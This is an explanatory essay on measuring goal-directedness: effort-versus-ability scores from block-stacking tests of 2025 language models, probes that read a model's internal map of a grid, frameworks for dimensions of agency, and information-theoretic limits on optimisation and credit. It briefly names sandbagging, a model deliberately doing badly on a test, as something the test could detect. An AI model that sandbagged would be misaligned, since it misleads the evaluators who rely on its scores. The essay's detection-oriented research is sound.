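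## Separating effort from ability in language models

Language models have many abilities, so when one does a job badly, it may lack an ability the job needs, or it may have the ability and not use it. An achievement score is equally low in both cases.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025), Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish a model's effort from its ability. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. One can call this effort, as long as the word implies nothing about whether a model feels anything.

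### Performance as a share of ability

Their score compares three averages: the reward that the system actually earns on a task (R), the reward it would earn by acting at random (R_random), and the most it could earn by making full use of its abilities (R_full):

GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

A score of 1 means the system uses its abilities fully, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 shows that the tester has underestimated the system's abilities.

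Mouse A and Mouse B both get the cheese 80% of the time, and a mouse that moves at random gets it half the time. Mouse B always chooses the right direction, so it could not do any better on its slippery floor, and it scores 0.3/0.3 = 1. Mouse A's score depends on how often it *could* choose correctly:

| | Gets the cheese | Would get it with full use of its ability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse A, if it could always choose correctly | 80% | 100% | 0.6 |
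| Mouse A, if it could choose correctly 90% of the time | 80% | 90% | 0.75 |
| Mouse A, if 80% is the limit of its ability | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Mouse B | 80% | 80% | 1 |

Mouse A behaves identically in all three of its rows, so the tester can't tell which row is correct by watching it run for the cheese. The tester needs a separate test of the mouse's ability, such as rewarding it for turning its head towards the cheese. If it always turns the right way, it scores 0.6. If it turns the wrong way 20% of the time in this test too, it scores 1. But a mouse that is equally careless in both tests would also score 1, so the method detects a lack of effort only if the mouse tries harder in the simpler test.

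Changing the unit of utility doesn't affect the score, because the unit cancels out. However, the score divides each agent's gain by that agent's own ability, so it does not rank agents by what they achieve. A mouse that gets the cheese 60% of the time scores 1 if that is the best it can do, while a mouse that gets it 90% of the time scores 0.8 if it could always get it.

### Building towers from blocks

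Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and the simulation returns the result.

A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging several readings reduces the error. For example, if two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres tall, a model that measures each once will get their order wrong about 33% of the time. With 16 readings of each, this falls to about 4%.

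There are four main tasks, and simpler subtasks test the abilities that each one needs:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Find the two tallest blocks and stack them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing possible arrangements, calculating heights, picking the best arrangement |
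| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

Two of the tasks are harder than they sound. In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply has a 20% chance of containing an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Dividing blocks into two towers becomes very hard as the number of blocks grows, although five blocks allow only 15 arrangements.

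A simulation then estimates how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities. For Information Gathering, the simulation takes the true block heights from one of the model's runs and adds an error to each, drawn at random from the errors the model made when its only task was to estimate heights. It picks the two blocks that are tallest by these estimates and records their true combined height. It also records the combined height of two blocks picked at random, and repeats these steps 10,000 times.

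Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres tall. The tallest two-block tower is 17 centimetres, and a random one averages 15.3. If the simulated towers average 16.8 and the model's own towers average 16.3, the model scores (16.3 − 15.3)/(16.8 − 15.3), or about two thirds.

The other simulations have more steps. For Cognitive Effort, the simulation samples the number of arrangements the model could generate, creates that many at random, adds the model's typical errors in calculating heights, and chooses the best. It then moves some blocks to the other tower to reflect the mistakes the model made when picking an arrangement from a list.

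### Results from 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did each task and subtask 30 times. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores don't describe current models. The team also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often made up the simulation's replies.

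Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. *GDM paper*, a short post on the forum LessWrong (GDM stands for Google DeepMind), puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, but doesn't give figures for each task. Several models used their abilities fully on Cognitive Effort. On Information Gathering and the Combined task, even the top two models seemed to fall slightly short of full use, though the gap was within the margin of error.

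Good performance and a high score did not always go together. No model performed perfectly on Plan and Execute, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they built towers about as well within the larger task as when building was tested separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so their scores were lower.

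The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took significantly fewer readings per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

Everitt and colleagues added an instruction to "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt for Information Gathering, or told the model that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement raised its performance a little and discouragement lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what they expected from full use of its abilities.

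This can be consistent with a score above 95%, though it is surprising. With five blocks, a random pair is on average 2.5 centimetres shorter than the best one. Suppose a model's towers would be 0.1 centimetres short if it fully used its abilities, and are actually 0.2 centimetres short. Its score is then (2.5 − 0.2)/(2.5 − 0.1), or 96%, although its shortfall is twice what it needs to be. Because the random baseline is so much worse than both, a large relative difference in care hardly affects the score.

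The LessWrong post concludes that the test is mostly saturated, meaning it has little room left to show whether later models are more goal-directed. According to the post, the test could still help detect *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. An unexpectedly low score from a capable model would be a warning sign.

### Is it a stable trait?

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model rather than of the task. They compared this ranking with the results of two other tests.

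In one test, the model builds a tower of 15 blocks that falls when it reaches a certain height, and can then give up or start again. Willingness to rebuild matched the other scores for five of the eight models, but not for the three Gemini models. The second test, which resembles one that psychologists use to measure motivation in people, counted how many measurements a model took when it only had to estimate a height. The median number matched the scores for every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average matched much less well because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, so a high count can reflect a malfunction instead of persistence.

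Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields. Four overlapping tasks with the same blocks are a start, but models could behave consistently on them for reasons specific to stacking blocks.

### Do the abilities simply combine?

The simulation assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can do the whole. If combining the parts is difficult, a low score may reflect a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. In three of the four tasks, however, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best.

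Long conversations could also contribute to the shortfall, since language models often do worse as the text they process grows longer. To test this, the team led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length does not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception. It did worse in long conversations on the Combined task with four or more blocks, so part of its low score there may be unrelated to effort.

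The published transcripts show how hard it can be to identify the cause of a failure. In a Combined run with three blocks, Gemini 1.5 Flash's lower tower was 5.8 centimetres high when 8.7 was possible. The best arrangement was to leave the tallest block on its own, but the model put it on top of a shorter one. More readings would not have helped, because the model's readings had already shown that the blocks were about 6, 8 and 6 centimetres tall. The failure could be mistaken for too little measuring because the model took only five readings in total, compared with three when it only had to estimate one height.

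In a Plan and Execute run, a model worked out the best arrangement of three blocks, then stacked the wrong pair after one of its actions went wrong. The score counts this as unused ability, but a person who did the same might have been trying hard and lost track of the plan.

Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, then took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest. It averaged only 2.5 readings per block but still built the best possible tower. Finding the tallest blocks doesn't require precise heights for those that are clearly short, as reporting their heights would. Everitt and colleagues accept that fewer readings would be justified if the models still found the best arrangement, but most did not.

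The simulation may also slightly overestimate what full use of a model's abilities would achieve. The typical error in measuring a 10-centimetre block is twice that for a 5-centimetre block, but the simulation ignores height when it draws errors. In Information Gathering, the difficult comparisons are usually between tall blocks, where real errors are larger.

Finally, the score measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, which could discourage careful measurement. A model that stops early might be pursuing brevity or speed very effectively.

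### Acting on a mistaken map

A system can also try hard and have the necessary skills, but be wrong about its surroundings. Mouse A might always go where it smells cheese, but have a nose that misleads it 20% of the time. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

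The model's behaviour alone gave mixed evidence. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the team removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It was able to ignore the key, since it usually did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

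To find out where the model "thought" it was, they trained a *probe*, a small separate network that takes the model's internal activity and predicts what is in each square. The probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it was poor at locating walls. Arghal and colleagues then checked whether each of the model's moves was correct on the real grid and on the map that the probe had produced:

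| Density of walls | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the probe's map | Mistaken moves that were correct on the probe's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (a maze with one route) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the mistaken moves would have been right if the probe's map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a vague picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

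The figure probably overstates this, because several of the four moves can be correct on an open grid, so some agreement would occur by chance. In the maze, where only one move is ever correct, the share falls to 37.4%. The model's moves also usually fitted the real grid better than the probe's map, which would be odd if the model acted on that map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to restricting the probe to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but this also gives any move more ways to count as correct.

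After the model finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy at reading the map fell from 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (random guessing would score 25%). A tester who looks only at the end of the reasoning may therefore detect which move the model intends to make but miss much of the information about the map that led to it.

Being able to read a map from the model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it. The team tested this by replacing some of the activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

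### Agency apart from intelligence

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure agency in a similar way, by training probes on a model's internal activity. They complain that existing tests of AI agents mix agency with intelligence, since most of them count completed tasks. They propose three dimensions of agency instead:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
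- *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed without asking people for guidance.
- *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

A system could in principle score high on one dimension and low on another. For example, Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure should persist in its goals but have flexible preferences and little independence. They want regulators to set limits on each dimension, and insurers to charge more for systems that score higher.

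The dimensions are not as independent of intelligence as Boddy and Joseph intend. They describe a system as operating independently by making reasonable assumptions from context, and as persisting by adapting its strategy. Both take ability. A weak model might give up because it can't think of another approach. To separate effort from ability, a tester would need to compare what the model does with what it can do, much as Everitt and colleagues do, perhaps by first checking whether it can find another approach when asked for one.

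Boddy and Joseph also hope to control each dimension with a slider that adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity. Earlier researchers did this for a chatbot's assumptions about its user, such as age and education. Boddy and Joseph have not tested it for agency, and the work on GPT-OSS-20B suggests that it could be difficult. In that work, a linear probe, the kind Boddy and Joseph propose, identified only 39% of squares on a medium-sized grid, while a more complex probe identified 76%. Changing a single layer had no effect. Persistence may be easier to find than a map of a grid, but this still has to be tested.

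Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction, and *efficacy* is the capacity to affect the environment. *Goal complexity* rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system has to balance, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. They rate four systems:

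| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo's car acts more independently than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but handles a narrower range of tasks. A profile applies to a system in a particular setting, because new tools can raise the same model's levels.

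Efficacy combines how much control a system has with the kind of environment it controls. Slight control over physical objects and complete control of a simulation both rate level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the ratings are rough. They give AlphaGo level 1 because it can affect only a game of Go, but they also credit it with complete mastery of that game, which might seem to warrant level 3.

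They suggest empowerment as one way to measure control, on a scale from 0 to 1. Control is slight below 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67 up. Mouse A scores 1 and Mouse B scores 0.28. Since their box is a physical environment, Mouse A would reach level 5, the same as a system in full control of critical infrastructure, while Mouse B would be at level 3. The scale needs a common measure of how much there is to control, or a mouse will score high just because its box is small.

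None of the four dimensions measures effort, because the levels describe what a system can do. Two copies of a model could have the same profile even if one measured each block once and the other kept measuring until it was sure.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that agency requires an observer to be able to trace a system's actions to its beliefs and preferences, in addition to autonomy and goal-directedness. This is easy in their small models, which store beliefs and preferences explicitly, but much harder in a language model, where even a map of a simple grid is difficult to recover.

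Treating the dimensions of agency separately lets researchers vary one while holding the others fixed. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied autonomy in stories where an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the system's causal role at 62 when a user had told it to hack the accounts, and at 80 when the user had asked only for money and the system chose the method. When the system also set the goal itself, the rating was 78, which was not significantly different from 80.

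## How far an agent's influence reaches and how much of an outcome is its own

In the stories about hacked bank accounts, the theft followed directly from what the AI system did. Most goals lie further away, and other people and chance events come between the action and the result. Suppose a director decides yes or no and sends her decision down a line of assistants, each of whom has a 10% chance of passing on the opposite of what he heard. If yes and no are equally likely, her influence fades like this:

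| Assistants so far | Chance that the message is right | Information about her decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 bits |

After five assistants, the message is right two-thirds of the time. A coin toss would be right half the time, so very little of her influence remains.

Information theorists call the rule behind this the *data-processing inequality*. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

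I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X is the director's decision, Y is what one assistant says, and Z is what the next assistant says. Nothing anyone does to Y can add to the information it contains about X.

John Wentworth applies the inequality to long chains in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the party game of whispering a message along a line. The information can never increase, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Close to that limit, each step loses almost nothing, so whatever survives a long chain must be something that the later steps pass on almost perfectly. In the game, the words are soon lost, but the last player might still guess how long the message was. One commenter found the mathematics close to a tautology and saw no general way to work out which features of a system will last.

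Making extra copies can slow the loss. In Wentworth's example, somebody cuts two pieces of string to match a third, throws the third away, and repeats this with each new piece. Suppose each cut has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and their average length is typically off by about 1 millimetre, however many more rounds follow. With only one copy per round, the error after ten rounds would be about 3.2 millimetres and still growing.

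### Observing and correcting

The director can do better than sending copies. Suppose she listens to what the fourth assistant is about to say and can have him say the opposite. His message is wrong 30% of the time, but she remembers her decision and can correct him each time. Only the fifth assistant's error then remains, so 0.53 bits reach the end instead of 0.08. If she mishears one message in ten, 0.32 bits reach the end. This doesn't break the data-processing inequality, because her decision now also reaches the end through her own memory.

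A person who leaves a will cannot correct anything after her death, so every lawyer or heir who misreads it weakens her influence. A person who runs a shop and checks the accounts every month can keep making corrections. Mistakes from years ago no longer matter if she has put them right, and her influence over next year's profits depends mainly on her latest correction and what happens after it. But pursuing a goal continuously demands more of an agent than making a single plan. The agent has to survive, remember the goal, notice the current situation and still have the means to change it.

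### Optimisation at a distance

In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth (2022) defines an agent partly by distance. He counts only the optimisation of things far from the system, meaning that many layers of cause and effect lie in between. Without this condition, anyone could claim that a rock, like Dennett's lectern, "wants" to do exactly what it does. The distance is often in time, as when somebody plans a party weeks ahead.

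This also narrows what counts as an action. Wentworth counts only what still has an effect many layers later. A person's skin and hair constantly bump into air molecules, but almost none of these collisions have a lasting effect on anything further away, so almost none count as actions. The exact boundary of the agent then matters less, so an observer can include a driver's car in the agent or leave it out.

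One objection is that any distant goal can become a goal about present actions if we give each action the expected value of its consequences. Wentworth agrees that this is possible, but points out that a goal about actions, like the rock's, need not correspond to any distant goal. He admits that he has not shown that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't.

One commenter raised two harder cases. The first was bacteria, which seem like agents even though they follow chemical gradients to food that is right next to them. Wentworth replied that a bacterium optimises its own future state, which is distant in time. The second was a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, and the commenter asked whether the person and the rock together are an optimiser. Wentworth answered that distance is only a necessary condition, and that a fuller account would also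 require the optimisation to be robust to changes in the environment.

Wentworth then proved that bits of optimisation cannot increase with distance from the system. He compares the actual world with a reference world in which the system's outputs follow some other distribution, such as random choice. The bits of optimisation at each layer are the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the reference one. Tilting a box so that a marble lands in one of 4 slots instead of any of 16 is 2 bits of optimisation. If the director always says yes and the reference is a coin toss, there is 1 bit at her desk, 0.53 after one assistant and 0.08 after five.

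The theorem limits what anyone can achieve through a narrow channel. A video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second receives 36 million bits in an hour. If the reference is random key presses, no player can guarantee an event that random play would produce with probability below 2^-36,000,000. If the reference is a keyboard that nobody touches, a single key press makes the divergence infinite, and the theorem sets no limit.

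The theorem also assumes that everything beyond the system's outputs responds to them the same way in both worlds. The director who listens and corrects breaks this assumption, because the end of the line behaves differently when she is there. Wentworth accepts that a model of agency should allow for such two-way interaction, and his sequel *Distributed Decisions* allows it between the optimiser and its target.

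The number of bits doesn't measure how large or important an effect is. A choice of a few bits can have enormous consequences, but it selects among only a few possible outcomes. One commenter imagined sending a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. This seems to break the limit because the code contains few bits, but Wentworth replied that the sender could not choose what the superintelligence would aim at without sending more bits.

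### What one bit of observation can buy

An agent can gain influence over an outcome by observing more. In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, Wentworth conjectured that each bit observed adds at most one bit of optimisation. He measures optimisation by giving the agent a random goal and calculating how much an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. In his first example, the outcome is 0 if the agent's action matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that can't see the hidden bit gets each outcome half the time whatever it does. Seeing the bit lets the agent choose the outcome, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimisation.

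Wentworth later found that the conjecture is false. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a message of a million bits. A sender who guesses the password will be right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average she conveys roughly a billionth of a bit. If she knows the password, she conveys a million bits.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* agrees that there is no upper limit, but notes that somebody must first set up the world to allow this, as a bank does when it attaches a password to an account. The user must also know how the lock works, and writing out those rules in full takes more bits than the optimisation they allow. The author doubts this is a strict theorem, because people can know the rules in a compressed form.

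Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, did prove a one-for-one limit, but for a different quantity. They measure how much a controller reduces the entropy of a system, which makes its final state more predictable. An *open-loop* controller acts without looking at the system, and a *closed-loop* controller looks first. Their inequality, which also appears in their earlier paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, is

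ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller can achieve, and I(X; C) is the information that the closed-loop controller's actions carry about the system's initial state. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares an open-loop controller to earplugs, which muffle every sound alike, and a closed-loop controller to noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

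The same post describes a guessing game. A computer picks five random binary digits, which have an entropy of 5 bits, and a player enters five of her own. If the two strings match, the computer outputs five zeros, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees none of the computer's digits can lower the entropy of the output only to 4.94 bits. One who sees the first four and always guesses 1 for the last lowers it to 2.83 bits, and one who sees all five can lower it to zero. Seeing the fifth digit can therefore lower the entropy by a further 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total gain from everything the player sees but not the gain from each extra digit.

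*Do-Divergence* proves a similar limit that is easier to apply to the mice. It compares an agent with a blind copy that takes each action just as often but ignores what it observes. The KL divergence between their outcomes is at most the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations. A blind copy of either mouse gets the cheese half the time, while the mouse itself gets it 80% of the time, which is a divergence of 0.28 bits. Mouse A's choices carry 0.28 bits about where the cheese is, so all of this information shows up in the results. Mouse B's choices carry a full bit, but the slippery floor destroys 0.72 bits of it.

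This limit also helps explain the password case. For any one message, knowing the password raises the chance of success from 1/2⁵⁰ to certainty, a gain of 50 bits for 50 bits observed. The total reaches a million bits because the same password works for every message the sender might want to send.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem suggests a way to show that a successful system must have information about its surroundings, but it sometimes shows nothing. *Goal-directed optimisation requires information* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to go out dressed for the weather and gets it right 99% of the time. This agent must have information about the weather, but the theorem can't show this because the open-loop baseline is too high: an agent that always stays at home produces a perfectly predictable result without any information. The 2026 post measures how close the outcomes are to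 a goal instead of how predictable they are. Its version of the theorem, which includes a correction term, proves that the agent has information about the weather.

### Distant goals leave evidence nearby

If a system aims at something years away, an observer may not have to wait years to find out. MacDermott and colleagues prove a result about what they call *pseudo-terminal goals*. Let D be the system's decisions, T a distant target and S a set of variables in between. If S is known and the decisions then reveal nothing more about T,

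MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

Suppose again that Mr Jones waters his lawn in order to sell his house, and that the watering affects the price only through the lawn. His behaviour is then at least as goal-directed towards the lawn as towards the price. Any utility function over prices can be converted into one over states of the lawn by giving each state the average utility of the prices it leads to. The new function gives every watering policy the same expected utility as the old one, so it predicts his behaviour equally well. A search over all utility functions for the lawn includes this one, and may find one that predicts better. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a system with goals for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow.

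The condition can easily fail. Suppose buyers want green lawns in some years and brown, drought-friendly ones in others, with equal probability, and Mr Jones reads in the newspaper which they want. He waters only when they want green. Wanting a high price predicts his choice perfectly, so that goal scores 1 bit. A goal about the lawn alone scores zero, because he keeps it green half the time. The condition fails because his decisions still give information about the price once the state of the lawn is known, since both depend on fashion. If the analyst adds the current fashion to S, the condition holds and the score rises to 1 bit.

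Near-term evidence may not show which distant goal the system has. A green lawn would suit a house sale, a garden party or a lawn competition equally well. Moving the target closer to the system's outputs also makes the score less informative. If the target is the system's own actions, even a rock could score highly. An analyst therefore needs variables that are close enough to observe but far enough from the system's outputs for a high score to be informative.

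### The reach of goals

The developmental biologist Michael Levin uses the term *cognitive light cone* for how far a system's goals can extend in space and time. (In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it or be affected by it without anything travelling faster than light.) A bacterium's goals concern the chemicals around it over the next few minutes. A dog's goals extend to its home and its next meal, but probably not to what happens in the next town a month from now. A person can work for something that will happen after her death.

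Levin also applies the idea to parts of bodies. Cells that communicate can build and repair an organ, a far larger goal than any of them could pursue alone. He describes cancer as a shrinking of the cone, in which cells lose contact with the rest of the body and go back to pursuing goals the size of a single cell.

A system's effects can reach much further than its goals, or much less far. A bacterium that starts an epidemic can affect whole continents, but its goals stay small. A woman who plants oaks for people in the 23rd century has a very distant goal, even if a storm destroys the saplings next winter. A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance* asked about a laser beam that carries the text of the Bible into space. The text might survive over a vast distance, but nothing in the beam would correct its course or restore a missing verse.

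There is no agreed formula for the size of the cone, but one could estimate it by changing things at different distances and watching whether the system adapts. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn seems to be planning for winter. If it kept burying them after many winters of free food, its goal might be only to get each nut into the ground. Storing food for winter would then be natural selection's "goal", insofar as natural selection has one. This test works better for short distances than for long ones, because an experimenter can't change the 23rd century to see whether a person cares about it, only what that person believes about it.

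### Sharing the credit

Several agents often contribute to the same result, so it may be unclear how much of it is due to each. Suppose two robots tidy a room together, either could have done it alone, and without them the room would have been tidy with probability 1/2048. The room still gets tidy if we remove either robot, so each seems to contribute 0 bits, even though together they contribute 11.

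The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides all 11 bits between the robots. We imagine the robots arriving one at a time, credit each with the improvement it makes on arrival, and average over all possible orders of arrival. The first robot to arrive adds 11 bits and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 5.5 bits.

These shares add up to the correct total, but robots that do different things can get the same share. If the job needs both robots, because one lifts the furniture while the other sweeps, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 11 bits, so each again gets 5.5. In another version, robot One tidies the room while robot Two waits, ready to start if One fails. Two never moves, but it gets 5.5 bits because it would have done the job alone.

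Research on *actual causation*, which studies what caused a particular event, handles the standby case better. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that lets us hold some of the actual facts fixed while we imagine removing a cause. Two tidied nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove One, the room stays untidy, so One caused the tidiness and Two did not.

Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) turned this approach into a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of her supporters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If she wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. The robots score as follows:

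| | Removal (One, Two) | Shapley value (One, Two) | Responsibility (One, Two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tidy, either would do | 0, 0 bits | 5.5, 5.5 bits | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both tidy, the job needs both | 11, 11 bits | 5.5, 5.5 bits | 1, 1 |
| One tidies, Two is on standby | 0, 0 bits | 5.5, 5.5 bits | 1, 0 |

Removal is the right measure for someone deciding whether to sell one robot, because it measures the effect of losing that robot. The Shapley value suits someone who has to share out a fixed reward, though a hundred interchangeable robots would get only 0.11 bits each. Responsibility best describes who did the work, but it is not measured in bits, and the shares need not add up to any particular total. All three depend on a model of what would have happened otherwise, and the Shapley value needs one for every combination of contributors, which means 1,024 for ten robots.

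### Side effects and luck

A robot can be fully responsible for an outcome it did not intend. Suppose it tidies the room and the noise wakes a baby. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. If the room were going to be tidy anyway, the robot would stay in its dock, so it intends the room to be tidy. If the baby were going to wake anyway, the robot would still tidy, so waking the baby is a side effect. A measure of effective goal-directed action therefore counts only the 11 bits for the tidy room.

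Intention alone doesn't rule out luck. In Chisholm's example, a nephew means to kill his uncle and does so with his car, but he would have run over any pedestrian in that spot. If the uncle had taken another road, the nephew would not have hit him. If the nephew had been following him, the car would have taken that road too. We can therefore test for luck by varying the circumstances and checking whether the action still achieves the goal. This test measures how much an outcome depends on luck, but philosophers want to know what makes a single case accidental.

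Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, which is the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it knows before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has a live bullet, although none knows which. Only the marksman with the live bullet is responsible for the death, but each is to blame to degree 1/10. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes, so we can judge a choice by its expected result even when the actual result depends on chance.

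How much of an agent's success is due to luck can also depend on how the agent works. Suppose Mouse A gets the cheese in about 80 of 100 trials. It may smell the cheese clearly in 60 trials and guess in the other 40, getting 20 right by luck. Or it may always go where the smell seems to come from and be wrong a fifth of the time, in which case all 80 successes come from aiming at the cheese. The record of its choices would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to find out what the mouse smelled to tell them apart.

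## Whether agency belongs to the system or to the description

There may be no fact about what a system is trying to do, or whether it is an agent at all, because an observer can always find some goal that fits its behavior. By contrast, there is a fact about what a mouse smelled before it moved, even if it is hard to discover.

### A goal for every behaviour

For anything a system does, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else, and the system then maximises its utility perfectly. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research group AI Impacts, makes the same point about any observable history of behaviour. By this standard, even a rock has the goal of staying where it is and always achieves it. A utility function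 that values all outcomes equally also fits the rock, because anything the rock did would be optimal.

Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's show that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if maximising expected utility. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that this doesn't make an agent goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts his reasoning but argues that it misses a connection between consistency and goals.

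The connection is easier to see if utility can depend only on results. Suppose a woman with a cup of tea pays a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She has wasted three pence if she cares only about drinks and money, but not if she enjoys swapping.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that experiments alone cannot expose trivial goals. The paper assumes an observer who already knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer attributes to the system a goal and a possibly false belief about what kind of world it is in. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of reaching the goal in that kind of world.

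They prove that every system has a permissible attribution. For any system that doesn't act at random, there is even one under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one: it believes that it must act exactly as it does or lose all chance of success for good. The rock stays put because it believes that moving would ruin everything. (Random behaviour can't be the only optimal one, because if a mixture of two behaviours is optimal, each of them is optimal alone.)

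Requiring the beliefs to respond sensibly to evidence doesn't help. If the system has no limits on memory or computation, the observer can always choose beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, provided the system also assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. McGregor and colleagues see these results as a challenge to anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. They admit that their framework can't rank the attributions, and doubt that the trivial ones are ever very useful.

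### Two ways to exclude trivial goals

MacDermott and colleagues note that every measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude these goals. One way is to penalise complicated utility functions. This deals well with arbitrary behaviour because, as with Yudkowsky's coin tosses, stating the behaviour as the goal takes as many bits as the goal saves.

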